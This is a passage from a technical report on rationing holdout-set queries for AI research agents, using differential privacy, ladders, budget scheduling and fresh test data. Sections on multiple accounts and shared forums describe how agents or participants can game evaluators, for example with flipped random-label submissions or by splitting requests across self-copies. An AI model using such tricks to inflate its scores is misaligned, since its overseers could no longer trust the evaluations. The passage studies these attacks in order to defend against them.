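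1. adds Laplace noise of scale $2/(\varepsilon n)$ to the threshold;
2. adds fresh noise of scale $4/(\varepsilon n)$ to each candidate's score;
3. replies "no" while the noisy scores stay below the noisy threshold;
4. replies "yes" when one reaches it, charges $\varepsilon$, and draws new noise for the threshold.

A thousand noes followed by a yes use the same $\varepsilon$ as a yes on its own. Replacing one holdout example changes each accuracy score by at most $1/n$. If the noisy threshold were also $1/n$ higher, every no would still be a no, so a single shift of the threshold is enough however many noes there are.

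The candidate that received a yes may have a score $1/n$ lower, and the threshold is $1/n$ higher, so the candidate's noise must be $2/n$ higher for the answer to stay the same. With the noise scales above, this shift and the threshold's shift each change the probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Together they change it by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition of an $\varepsilon$-private answer requires.

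The noes do cost some accuracy, because every query is another chance for an unusually large error. With 95% probability, all replies up to the first yes are correct for candidates whose scores are at least

$$\frac{8\ln(40k)}{\varepsilon n}$$

away from the threshold, where $k$ is the number of queries. With 50,000 examples and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is 1.6 points for 500 queries and 2.2 points for 30,000.

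The one-bit ladder has a similar advantage without adding noise, because extra queries barely widen its margin as long as the cap on improvements stays in place. With both methods, a group of agents can test many poor candidates while using little of their shared budget, but each yes answer uses some of it.

### Charges that depend on earlier answers

The composition formulas above assume that the evaluator fixes the number of answers and the privacy loss of each before the search begins. The evaluator may instead decide these during the search, for example by giving rough scores at first and more precise ones to the best candidates. The privacy loss of the next answer then depends on earlier answers.

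A privacy filter is a stopping rule for this situation. Before releasing an answer, the evaluator adds the query's charge to the total of all previous charges and refuses the query if the new total would exceed the budget. The check has to come first because a released answer can't be taken back.

With concentrated differential privacy, the filter is a running total of $\rho$. Suppose the holdout set has 50,000 examples and the budget is 0.002, enough for 1,000 scores with one point of noise. After 600 such scores, 0.0008 remains. The evaluator could use it for another 400 scores of the same kind, or for 16 scores with 0.2 points of noise, since a score with a fifth of the noise uses 25 times as much of the budget.

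Advanced composition is harder to turn into a filter, because its formula isn't a simple sum and its usual proof requires charges fixed in advance. Newer proofs allow adaptively chosen charges with almost no increase in the total. The overall budget still has to be fixed beforehand, because raising it when a promising candidate appears would invalidate the guarantee.

REUSE also adjusts its charges during the search, but without noise. The one-bit ladder is less flexible because the evaluator must fix both its limits at the start.

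### Agents that query in parallel

Suppose ten agents each have their own Thresholdout evaluator, all using the same holdout set. The agents talk during the search, so an answer to one can change what another asks next. Theorems that require each mechanism to finish before the next begins don't cover this case.

Concurrent composition covers the case where queries to several mechanisms are mixed together. Vadhan and Wang (2021) began the study of this problem in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*. For mechanisms with a $\delta$ of zero, they showed that the privacy guarantee under mixed queries is no worse than the best one for mechanisms that each give a single answer. When $\delta$ was above zero, their guarantee was weaker than even basic composition.

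*Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) closed this gap and proved similar results for Rényi and concentrated differential privacy. An attacker gains nothing by switching between evaluators mid-search. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the evaluator can therefore calculate each mechanism's privacy loss separately and still get a guarantee for the whole group.

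The privacy losses still add up, so ten evaluators that each have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 1 under basic composition, whatever order the queries come in. The theorem also requires that the evaluators don't exchange information. A shared best score breaks this condition, because an improvement by one agent changes the threshold for the others.

When agents share one best score, the evaluator should treat the whole system as one mechanism and queue their submissions. Agents that submit before seeing the latest answer don't weaken the guarantee, because they know less than the proof allows for. The order of the queue must not reveal anything about the hidden scores.

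### Who gets the next query?

Luo and colleagues treat a privacy budget as a shared resource, like processors or memory. Their system, PrivateKube, adds it to the resources managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning work to computers. PrivateKube is meant to protect people whose data a company uses to train many models, but the scheduling problem is similar for a holdout set. Privacy budget can't be reused after a job uses it, unlike a processor, which is free again when the job ends.

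Luo and colleagues' algorithm, Dominant Private Block Fairness (DPF), releases the privacy budget gradually so that the first few jobs don't use all of it, as they would under an ordinary scheduler. The operator chooses a number $N$, and each of the first $N$ jobs to arrive unlocks $1/N$ of the budget. DPF then grants the smallest waiting request first. A job gets its full request or nothing, because a training run with too little privacy budget may produce a useless model.

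Suppose a budget of ten units serves five agents, so each arrival unlocks two units. The agents arrive in alphabetical order:

| Agent | Units requested | First come, first served | DPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | granted | still waiting |
| B | 1 | granted | granted |
| C | 2 | refused | granted |
| D | 4 | refused | granted |
| E | 2 | refused | granted |

When D arrives, eight units are unlocked and B and C have used three, so DPF can grant D more than its two-unit fair share. E gets its fair share immediately because DPF guarantees this to any of the first $N$ jobs that request no more than that share. A's request is still too large for the remaining units.

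In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, three-quarters of the requests were for 1% of the budget and the rest were for 10%. Serving requests in order of arrival granted 28, and sharing the budget evenly granted at most 38. DPF granted up to 100, with some delay, but it reached 100 only by spending the entire budget on the small requests.

The number of granted requests is therefore a poor measure of how much useful research gets done. *DPack* (2022) aims for efficiency instead and argues that efficiency conflicts with fairness. For a holdout set, the evaluator could prioritize candidates with the largest gains on development data. This uses none of the holdout budget, but it gives agents a reason to overfit their development sets.

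Luo and colleagues also prove that a job can't benefit from overstating or understating its needs. The proof assumes that a job is useless unless it gets everything it requests, which fits a training run better than a series of queries, since an agent that wants 50 queries can usually do something with 30. An agent that can launch copies of itself could also split one large request into many small ones and move up the queue. *DPBalance* (2024) calculates shares for each analyst as well as for each job, which would let the evaluator count all of a developer's agents together.

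### Ten agents and 50,000 examples

The one-bit bound shows how much communication between agents matters. Suppose ten agents share a holdout set of 50,000 examples, and each may make 50 queries and up to seven improvements. Bertran and colleagues' formula still gives the margin, but the evaluator has to count every history that could influence a model and divide the 5% failure probability among all the group's improved models. Each model's share is $0.05/70$ if the agents use ten separate ladders, which can produce 70 improved models, and $0.05/7$ if the whole group uses a single ladder, which produces at most seven.

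The evaluator could organize the search in four ways. The margins below are for the seventh improvement:

- **A tenth of the data for each agent.** Each agent has about 14 million possible histories and 5,000 examples, which gives a margin of 4.9 points.
- **The whole set for every agent, with no communication.** The number of histories behind a model is the same, but there are ten times as many examples. The margin falls to 1.6 points.
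- **One common best score, with seven improvements for the whole group.** The improvements can fall anywhere among 500 queries, so there are about 21 trillion histories. The margin is 1.9 points.
- **A separate ladder for each agent, with all answers pooled.** Any model can now depend on the histories of all ten agents, which have about $10^{72}$ possible combinations. The margin is 4.2 points.

The differences become much larger with more agents. The next table keeps the same 50,000 examples and the same limits, again with margins in percentage points:

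| Arrangement | 10 agents | 100 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the data | 4.9 | 16.3 | over 100 |
| Whole set, no communication | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Common best score, seven improvements in all | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Separate ladders, pooled answers | 4.2 | 12.9 | over 100 |

If the agents never communicate, each model depends on only one agent's answers, which fit in 24 bits. Adding agents then has little effect, because it only splits the 5% failure probability among more of them. If the agents pool their answers, the bits add up, so ten agents have about 240 bits and 30,000 agents have more than enough to store the whole answer key.

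The margin of 4.9 points from splitting the data holds even if the agents tell each other everything, because each part of the data can influence the search only through the answers given on that part. If ten agents all use the whole set and talk freely, the margin is slightly smaller, at 4.2 points.

The common best score is attractive because its margin grows slowly and the agents can share every answer. But the cap on improvements has to be low, because the margin would be about 4.5 points if the group could make 70 improvements, as ten separate agents can. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, single agents often reached seven improvements within 50 queries, so ten agents working together might reach the cap long before they had used their 500 queries.

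### Shared leaderboards and forums

A forum where agents post what worked can turn isolated agents into a pooled group, even if no post mentions the holdout set. If an agent shares the code of its current best model, the others learn from that choice which changes got a yes. A common code repository has the same effect, and so does AIRA2's shared database, which contains exact search scores rather than single bits.

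Agents can still share training results, development scores and bug reports without widening the margin, as long as they obtained them without using the evaluator's answers. One practical rule would be to let an agent post an idea only before submitting it. The agent would also have to keep the answers to its earlier submissions from influencing which ideas it posts, which is difficult to enforce unless a fresh agent writes the posts.

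People can also pass information between agents. If a developer picks the best model from ten finished runs, the 1.6-point margin still applies because it covers all the models at once. But if the developer then restarts every agent from the winner's code, each new model depends on the answers given to the winning agent as well as those given to its own.

Sharing only the winner's code widens the margin much less than a forum does. Suppose the evaluator announces the winner after the first 50 queries, and ten new agents receive its code and nothing else from the first round. Each new agent gets a new ladder with the same limits. Its model depends on which agent won, the winner's history and its own history. The margin over both rounds is about 2.1 points, half the margin for pooling all the answers in a single round.

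All these figures are worst-case guarantees. Bertran and colleagues tested single explorers, so their results don't show how much a group would overfit in practice. Agents that share useful findings may also produce better models, which could justify a wider margin.

### One participant with many accounts

Zheng studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where one participant may secretly open several accounts. The Ladder keeps a separate best score for each account, but the participant sees all of them. He proves that the number of holdout examples needed for a leaderboard error of $\epsilon$ is at most of order

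$$\frac{M\log k}{\epsilon^3},$$

where $M$ is the number of accounts and $k$ the total number of submissions. The number of submissions matters only through its logarithm, but ten times as many accounts require about ten times as much data.

His inequality requires at least 131,000 holdout examples with one account and 1.2 million with ten, for 1,000 submissions, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence. The proof counts transcripts, as in the ten-agent example. Each account can change its best score about $1/\epsilon$ times, so $M$ accounts can together produce about $M/\epsilon$ changes.

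This is an upper limit on the data needed, and Zheng acknowledges that the Ladder may need less. But a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, because it has to publish the first score for each account. The leaderboard then offers no more protection than one that shows every score. In Zheng's simulation of such a leaderboard with 1,000 examples, random guessing and majority voting raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

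The one-bit ladder has the same weakness, although the attack needs two submissions per account. An attacker submits a list of random yes/no labels, which counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. It then submits the same list with every label reversed, learns from the reply which list is more than 50% accurate, and keeps that one. If 30,000 agents with separate ladders did this on 50,000 labels, a majority vote of their lists should score about 73%, while its true accuracy would be 50%. A cap of seven improvements per agent wouldn't help, since no agent needs more than two.

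Competition hosts limit daily submissions and disqualify participants who secretly use several accounts. An evaluator of research agents can prevent this more easily by keeping one account for all agents that can see each other's answers. An agent's copies and helpers should share its account, as should a restarted agent that reads the old log. A new agent that receives nothing from earlier searches can safely have its own ladder, as long as its answers don't reach the others.

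## How much search signal do coarse, noisy or scarce scores cost?

Protecting a holdout set makes it harder for agents to see which changes help. A single numerical model can compare how much signal each method loses. Suppose an evaluator compares a new candidate with the current best on 5,000 holdout examples. The disagreement rate is 10%, so on 500 examples only one of the two is right. This rate is realistic for small revisions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found rates of roughly 3% to 20% when language models rewrote their own instructions.

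### One comparison, six evaluators

The measured gain is the number of examples only the new candidate gets right, minus the number only the old one gets right, divided by 5,000. For small gains, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{5{,}000}}\approx 0.45\text{ percentage points},$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $n$ the number of examples. A true gain of 1 point is 2.2 standard errors above zero, so the better candidate scores higher about 99% of the time. A gain of 0.3 points is only 0.67 standard errors above zero, and the better candidate scores higher 75% of the time.

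Now the evaluator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score. The variance of the measured gain rises from 0.2 to 2.2 squared points, as if the holdout set were eleven times smaller. The table shows how often a candidate passes under this and other rules, ignoring ties:

| Rule for passing | No gain | 0.3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 50% | 75% | 99% | over 99% |
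| Higher score, with 1 point of noise on each | 50% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| Higher score, on only 500 examples | 50% | 58% | 76% | 92% |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 5% | 17% | 72% | over 99% |
| Measured gain above 1 point | 1% | 6% | 50% | 99% |
| REUSE, fourth query after two promotions | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4% | 69% |

Margins and tests reduce false promotions but reject some real gains. Noise also hides real gains, yet a useless candidate still passes half the time. Noise does protect the holdout set over many queries, a benefit that doesn't show up in a single comparison.

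A yes or no shows which of two candidates is ahead as reliably as exact scores do, because it gives the sign of the same measured difference. Exact scores also show the size of the difference, which helps when an agent combines several results, for example to learn whether longer training tends to help across several models. If the effect is small and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a yes or no carries $2/\pi$, or 64%, as much information as the measured difference, so the agent needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence.

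Scores also let the agent compare any two of its earlier candidates. Fifty scores allow 1,225 comparisons, while the one-bit ladder compares each candidate only with the best one so far.

### Optimization from comparisons

Theory suggests that a search can do without exact numbers. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied an optimizer that adjusts $D$ numerical settings to minimize an error function $f$ shaped like a smooth bowl. It can ask for a noisy value of $f$ at one point, or ask which of two points has the lower value. The comparison is correct with probability at least

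$$\frac12+\min\{\delta_0,\ \mu|f(x)-f(y)|^{\kappa-1}\},$$

where $\delta_0$ and $\mu$ are constants and $\kappa$ determines how quickly the answers become unreliable as the two values get closer. Normally distributed noise gives $\kappa=2$, which means that halving a small difference halves the advantage over tossing a coin. The holdout model behaves in much the same way. The better candidate scores higher 75% of the time with a gain of 0.3 points and 59% of the time with a gain of 0.1.

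In this case, no method can guarantee an expected remaining error below order $\sqrt{D/T}$ after $T$ comparisons, and the same limit applies to noisy values. Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm uses only comparisons, adjusts one setting at a time, and reaches $\sqrt{D^3/T}$ apart from logarithmic factors. With either kind of answer, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. The algorithm's bound is $D$ times higher than the limit, so when there are many settings, comparisons could still require many more queries than noisy values.

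Optimizers lose much more when they have no gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest. With noisy gradients, the remaining error can fall as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of queries. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many queries, rather than the hundred times as many needed with noisy values or comparisons.

These results don't transfer directly to research agents. In the theory, every answer has new, independent noise, so the optimizer can repeat a comparison and take the majority answer, but a fixed holdout set gives the same answer each time. A training program is also more complicated than a list of numerical settings. Still, the theory makes it less surprising that Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well with one-bit replies as with full scores. Meta's AIRA2 already uses rank to choose which programs to develop further.

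### When most changes are harmful

How much search signal is lost to an imperfect answer also depends on how good the average candidate is. In Hu and Tang's exploratory experiments, Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was only a sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

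To include this in the model, suppose that the candidates' true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent keeps every candidate that passes. The next table gives the expected change in population accuracy, in percentage points per 100 submissions, if the distribution stays the same and each comparison has its own error:

| Rule for passing | Half the candidates help | One in six helps |
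|---|---|---|
| Truly better (perfect knowledge) | +19.9 | +4.2 |
| Higher score | +14.9 | −0.1 |
| Higher score, with 1 point of noise on each | +6.4 | −12.7 |
| Measured gain above 0.4 points | +12.4 | +1.6 |
| Measured gain above 1 point | +4.9 | +0.6 |

When half the candidate changes help, accepting any change that scores higher works well. When only one in six helps, the average candidate lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and the harmful changes that pass cancel out the useful ones. Adding noise then makes the search reduce accuracy overall, because the agent accepts 37% of all candidates, and most candidates are bad.

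The 0.4-point margin comes from a formula that Hu and Tang adapt from decision theory. If the average effect is $m$, the standard deviation of the effects is $s$ and the standard error is $e$, the margin that maximizes the expected gain from one decision is

$$\tau^*=-m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

For the right-hand column, this is $0.5\times0.2/0.25=0.4$ points. With the added noise it would be 4.4 points, which almost no candidate would reach, so the agent would do best to ignore these scores and keep what it has.

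If candidates help on average, the best margin is negative, and the agent should accept some candidates that score slightly worse. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a similar case in robot control. The last policy in a series of improvements was the best, so a script that always took the latest one would have chosen correctly without any evaluation. Every strategy that relied on measured success rates ended up 5.6 to 10 points below that policy on held-out tests. Raising the promotion margin from 8 to 12 points roughly halved false promotions but could not close this gap.

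A search that accepts any higher score also comes, in effect, to require a margin of improvement, because each lucky score it accepts raises the score the next candidate must beat. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how many candidates such a search accepts if all are exactly as good as the starting system and their errors are independent. The expected number is 2.9 out of 25, or 6.5 out of 1,000.

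Useful candidates have to beat the same inflated record. If the agent has already submitted 25 useless candidates, a 0.3-point gain passes only about 17% of the time in the model, instead of 75%. A 1-point gain still passes about 86% of the time. The effect is weaker when candidates build on the current best, because their scores share some of its luck.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. When a change replaced an instruction that had won on the same 16 examples, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high on average, while their model predicted an overestimate of 9.7 points on new examples. In the one setting where they drew new examples for every round, the final gain was no higher, but they had only three runs.

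### The price of a cautious rule

Stricter acceptance rules can reject many useful changes when the holdout set is small. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents that revise themselves, gives an example with two validation tasks. A useful change improves each task with probability 0.5 and harms it with probability 0.1. If the evaluator accepts the change whenever more tasks improve than get worse, the change passes 65% of the time. If both tasks have to improve, it passes only 25% of the time. For a useless change that improves or harms each task with probability 0.1, the stricter rule lowers the acceptance rate from 17% to 1%.

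Hu and Tang ran full searches that accepted a candidate only if it passed a paired test at the 5% level. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 categories, these searches ended below searches that accepted any higher score, by 7.4 points with a smaller model and 12.3 points with a larger one. With 16 examples, a candidate with no losses needs at least five wins to pass, and a candidate with one loss needs seven. Two other rules, one calibrated on an earlier run and one that confirmed each winner on the other half of the data, didn't improve full searches either.

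The loss of search signal shrinks as improvements get larger. ZayxShawn reports that the PACE gate needed only a handful of decisive examples for a large improvement, but kept only 78% of a smaller, 18-point one.

An evaluator can also repeat runs only when the gain is small. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments. The system estimates the standard deviation between runs of identical code and immediately promotes a candidate if its gain exceeds two standard deviations. For smaller gains, it repeats the run with a different random seed and promotes the candidate only if both runs beat the champion. It records candidates that fail this check as near misses.

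If the champion's recorded score is accurate, this rule passes a useless candidate 26% of the time instead of 50%. It passes a candidate that is better by one standard deviation 73% of the time instead of 84%. The repeat run reduces only the effect of luck in training, though. If both runs are scored on the same holdout examples, a candidate that happens to suit those examples can benefit twice.

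### Stacking small changes

An agent can get around a coarse answer by combining several small changes in one submission. Suppose that each change gains 0.3 points and the gains add up. The disagreement with the current best also grows as more predictions change. Even if the disagreement rates add up in full, the total gain grows in proportion to the number of changes, while its standard error grows only as the square root. The table shows how often the combined candidate passes:

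| Changes combined | True gain | Disagreement rate | Higher score | With 1 point of noise on each | Gain above 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 10% | 75% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 30% | 88% | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 50% | 93% | 81% | 69% |

Stacking recovers the most under the 1-point margin. It also saves queries, since five changes need only one. The agent working under REUSE benefited when it combined several changes in a draft before submitting it.

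The disadvantage is that a yes applies to the whole bundle. Suppose four changes gain 0.3 points each and a fifth loses 0.5. The bundle gains 0.7 points and scores higher about 76% of the time, so the harmful change is often accepted with the others. The agent may then record it as a success and build on it.

To find the harmful change, the agent has to remove each change in turn and compare the results. Each comparison is as hard as judging a single change. Removing the harmful change raises the score about 87% of the time, but removing any particular useful one also raises it 25% of the time. Five such tests on the holdout set would use more queries than stacking saved, so it makes more sense to run them on development data.

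Stacking also depends on choosing changes that are likely to help. If the average change loses 0.5 points, five changes picked at random lose 2.5 points together on average. Near misses are good candidates because they have already scored above the champion once. But two changes that help separately may not work together.

### Tuning with very noisy scores

Research on federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, or clients, shows the effect strong noise can have on a real search. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), Kuo, Thaker and colleagues searched for good training settings on four data sets of images and text. They limited the number of clients that scored each setting and added Laplace noise for privacy.

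Their simplest method tried 16 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best score. Without privacy noise, about 100 clients were enough to get results close to those from all clients. With a privacy loss $\varepsilon$ of 1 and less than 1% of the clients, the search did about as well as picking settings at random. On CIFAR-10, the search often failed at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 even with all 100 clients. Their noise scale is the number of evaluations divided by the product of $\varepsilon$ and the number of clients, which is 160 percentage points here.

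Performance fell more for more sophisticated methods. Hyperband, for example, saves computing time by giving many settings a short trial and stopping the weak ones early. On each data set, the best method without noise was either Hyperband or BOHB, which combines early stopping with a model of the search space. With noise and only 1% of the clients, that same method became the worst. Both methods discard settings based on many rough evaluations, so noise leads to many early mistakes.

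These results overstate the problem for an ordinary holdout set. Kuo and colleagues protected all of a client's data, not just one example, and used basic composition to add up the privacy losses. With 5,000 separate examples and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the same formula gives a noise scale of 0.3 points for 16 scores and 20 points for 1,000, so an agent that runs thousands of experiments needs better accounting or fewer noisy queries. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023) reduces the privacy loss by choosing the settings on a random subset of the sensitive data.

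### Fewer examples, more candidates

Using fewer examples per score makes each one less accurate, but it can pay for more candidates. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, compared several systems that improve AI agents and programs, each with a budget of 1,500 evaluations. One evaluation meant running one candidate on one example. Two of the systems, GEPA and a version of AutoResearch, used a validation set to choose among candidates. Borthwick and colleagues ran both with 200 and with 100 validation examples, and the smaller set gave better test results in all eight comparisons:

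| Task | Change for GEPA | Change for AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI visual puzzles | +1.0 points | +4.0 points |
| Writing database queries | +3.2 points | +9.1 points |
| Questions about financial reports | +2.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Cloud scheduling | $3.2 saved | $1.9 saved |

If the size of the validation set made no difference, all eight results would favour the smaller one only once in 256 experiments. The individual differences are less certain, because the paper gives only one score for each setting and some differences are small.

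The numerical model helps explain the result. At a 10% disagreement rate, a comparison on 200 examples identifies a 3-point gain correctly 91% of the time, and a comparison on 100 examples does so 83% of the time. But with the smaller set, GEPA could fully evaluate about 13 candidates instead of 7. Borthwick and colleagues point to another advantage of the smaller set. Validation runs return only an average score, which doesn't help the system write the next candidate, while evaluations on training examples also show what went wrong.

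Their own system, RoboPhD, has no validation set. In each round, three agents compete on 20 randomly chosen training examples, and the system keeps chess-style Elo ratings. It had better test results than GEPA and AutoResearch on three of the four tasks. RoboPhD also differs from them in other ways, such as testing and revising each new agent before it competes. Without this step, its score on the financial questions fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, so the lack of a validation set can't alone explain the better results.

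RoboPhD's rankings are noisy. Borthwick and colleagues calculated that when three agents with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68% compete on 20 examples, the best agent comes first 45% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. The 45% appears to include ties for first place, since they also calculated that the agent has a 30.5% chance of winning a round outright. With 600 evaluations, the final Elo ranking put the best agent first 47% of the time after 30 rounds of 20 examples, and 52% after 10 rounds of 60. Small samples are therefore worse for ranking a fixed group of agents, and are only worth using if they lead to better agents.

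Hu and Tang's experiments fit this explanation. On a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA found 91 programs with 16 validation examples and 9 with 256. On TREC, the final program gained 18.5 points on held-out data with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256, so the extra search roughly made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, chooses from a fixed set of instructions, so a smaller validation set can't give it more candidates. Its gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256.

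### Learning from individual examples

Suppose a program that extracts dates from documents has an accuracy of 93%. You can't tell from the score what to change, but a list of the program's errors might show that it fails whenever the day comes before the month. A single fix could then correct most of them. *optimize_anything* (2026) describes a tool built on this idea, whose evaluators can return compiler errors, results for each test and records of what the program did, along with the score. The paper compares this information to a gradient because it can show a language model why a candidate failed and how to fix it, much as a gradient shows a numerical optimizer which way to move.

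*Meta-Harness* (2026) gives an agent files with the code, scores and full execution records of all earlier candidates, and lets it decide what to read. In RoboPhD, the candidates can also add diagnostic messages. The first program for the ARC-AGI puzzles contained one such message, and later programs contained more than 20, which reported intermediate results and where the program failed.

Few experiments isolate the benefit of this detail. The large gain from full records in *MoMHa* came from a single synthetic problem. *AT-AT* (2026), which improves the tools that AI agents use, lost its gains on airline and telecom customer-service tasks when the experimenters removed both the full records and an instruction to look for general solutions, so either change could have caused the loss.

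Giving out this detail from the holdout set would defeat the set's purpose. Even a separate score for each task can be enough for an attack. In Allouah and Duchi's attack on HELM Lite, another collection of language-model tasks, using task scores instead of records in the average score raised the false-winner rate from 0.8% to 99.2%.

### A development set as a substitute

Agents can get all this detail from a development set without using up the holdout set. If both sets come from the same source, each development example is as informative as a holdout example. The development score points in the right direction this often when the disagreement rate is 10%:

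| Development examples | 0.3-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 20,000 | 91% | over 99% |

An agent can detect small gains more reliably with 20,000 development examples than with exact scores on 5,000 holdout examples. It can test variations, try bundled changes separately and study individual errors on the development set, then ask the evaluator for a yes or no on the result. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit agents could have worked this way.

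A developer with only 5,000 labelled examples can use 4,000 for development and keep 1,000 to check the final candidate once. With 4,000 development examples, the agent still gets the direction of a 0.3-point gain right 73% of the time. The final check has a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 points for the one-bit ladder on all 5,000 examples at the seventh improvement. The split gives the agent much richer feedback for a similar final guarantee, but if the check shows that the agent has overfitted the development set, the developer has no unused examples for another attempt.

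*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* follows this division strictly. Its agents rank training strategies and choose the final model using only the scores inside the search. The system stores held-out examples, answers and scores in a separate record and keeps them out of the agents' memory.

A development set is a poor substitute if it comes from a different source. Suppose a change gains 0.5 points on the development population but loses 0.2 points on the data that matter. A comparison on 20,000 development examples will favour the change about 99% of the time, and collecting more examples will only make this error more likely. A yes-or-no comparison on 5,000 holdout examples would reject the change about two-thirds of the time.

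Kuo and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch by choosing settings on one public data set and using them on another. Settings transferred well between two image data sets and between two text data sets, and those chosen on the best substitute were competitive with those chosen using noise-free scores on the real data. Badly matched data could lead to worse settings than a random choice. But when privacy noise was strong, even some poorly matched data sets gave better results than the noisy scores.

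Development scores also become less reliable as the agent adapts to them, especially when the set is small. In their main experiment, Hu and Tang found that the final score on a reused set of 16 examples was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out data, compared with 1 to 5 points higher for a set of 256. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that already worked well, four searches with 16 examples raised the development score by an average of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on a banking task, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on the banking task.

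A few fresh examples can reveal this kind of illusory gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 examples that the search had never used. This took a tenth of the resources the search used, removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

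## When is fresh test data better than rationing the old set?

An evaluator can avoid much of this rationing by collecting new test examples. The agent's earlier work cannot depend on examples that had not yet been drawn, so its next candidate counts as fixed in advance. The amount of new data needed depends mostly on how often the evaluator replaces the set.

### The labels needed for 200 tests

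Sun and colleagues' detection formula, solved for the number of examples $n$, gives $n=2d\ln(2/\delta)/\Delta^2$ for a true gain $\Delta$, a disagreement rate $d$ and an error allowance $\delta$. Suppose the disagreement rate is 10% and the agent submits one candidate at a time. At its 200th test, after five promotions, it submits a candidate that is 1 point better. Then $n$ is $2{,}000\ln(2/\delta)$, and only $\delta$ differs between policies.

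With one test set for the whole run, REUSE has to cover about 2.5 billion possible histories at this point, and its allowance is $1.2\times10^{-17}$. That requires 79,300 labels.

If the evaluator draws a new test set after every promotion, the agent gets only "no" answers from each set until the evaluator retires it. Only one sequence of answers is therefore possible before a set is retired, so a plain Bonferroni correction is enough. At a significance level of 0.05/200 per test, each set needs about 18,000 labels, and the six sets need 107,800 in total. Using a separate set for each of the 200 tests would also take about 18,000 labels per set, or 3.6 million in total.

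| True gain | One reused set | New set after each promotion | New set for every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 881,000 | 1.2 million | 39.9 million |
| 0.5 points | 317,000 | 431,000 | 14.4 million |
| 1 point | 79,000 | 108,000 | 3.6 million |
| 2 points | 20,000 | 27,000 | 900,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples every figure in the table, so the ratios between the policies stay the same. The table uses a disagreement rate of 10% throughout. If the agent reaches 3 points by combining three changes and the disagreement rate rises to 30%, the reused set needs 26,000 labels instead of 8,800.

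The formula gives the gain at which detection becomes likely but not certain. Under a normal approximation, a candidate that is exactly 1 point better passes about 64% of the time on the reused set and 72% of the time on a fresh one. For a 90% chance of passing, the three policies need about 97,000, 147,000 and 4.9 million labels.

The allowances aren't quite comparable either, because REUSE covers a run of any length, while the fresh-set figures assume a limit of 200 tests. If the evaluator also limits the reused set to 200 tests and six promotions, and divides the 5% equally among all the comparisons that could arise, 58,000 labels are enough. The 108,000 labels for fresh sets are too few for a strict guarantee over the whole run. Nobody knows beforehand which tests will fall on which set, so each of the six sets needs its own share of the 5%, which raises the total to 129,000.

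Replacing the test set after each promotion therefore takes more labels than reusing one set, but only 1.4 to 2.2 times as many. With replacement, the evaluator can collect labels during the run, and needs only the first 18,000 if the agent never earns a promotion. With a single set, the evaluator has to collect all the labels before the search begins.

Retired test sets are also useful as development data, because the evaluator can give them to the agent with all their labels. By the sixth set, the agent would have received about 90,000 extra development examples. An evaluator who reuses one set withholds its 79,000 examples until the run ends. For an agent that is short of development data, replacing the set after each promotion looks better.

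A new set for every test costs 45 times as much as one reused set, so it makes sense only where labels are nearly free. A program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, gets its labels the next day without anyone labeling data by hand.

### Paying only for disagreements

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that helps developers decide when to replace a test set. Continuous integration means automatically testing every change to a program as soon as a developer submits it. With ease.ml/ci, the developer's organization specifies a condition, such as "at least 2 points more accurate than the old model", along with a tolerance, a confidence level and a number of tests. The system calculates how many labelled examples the test set needs, and raises an alarm when the set is due for replacement.

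The organization also chooses who hears the results:

- In the non-adaptive mode, the system accepts every change and sends the verdicts to an address the developer can't read.
- In the fully adaptive mode, the developer learns at once whether each change passed.
- In the hybrid mode, the developer also learns at once, but the first pass retires the test set.

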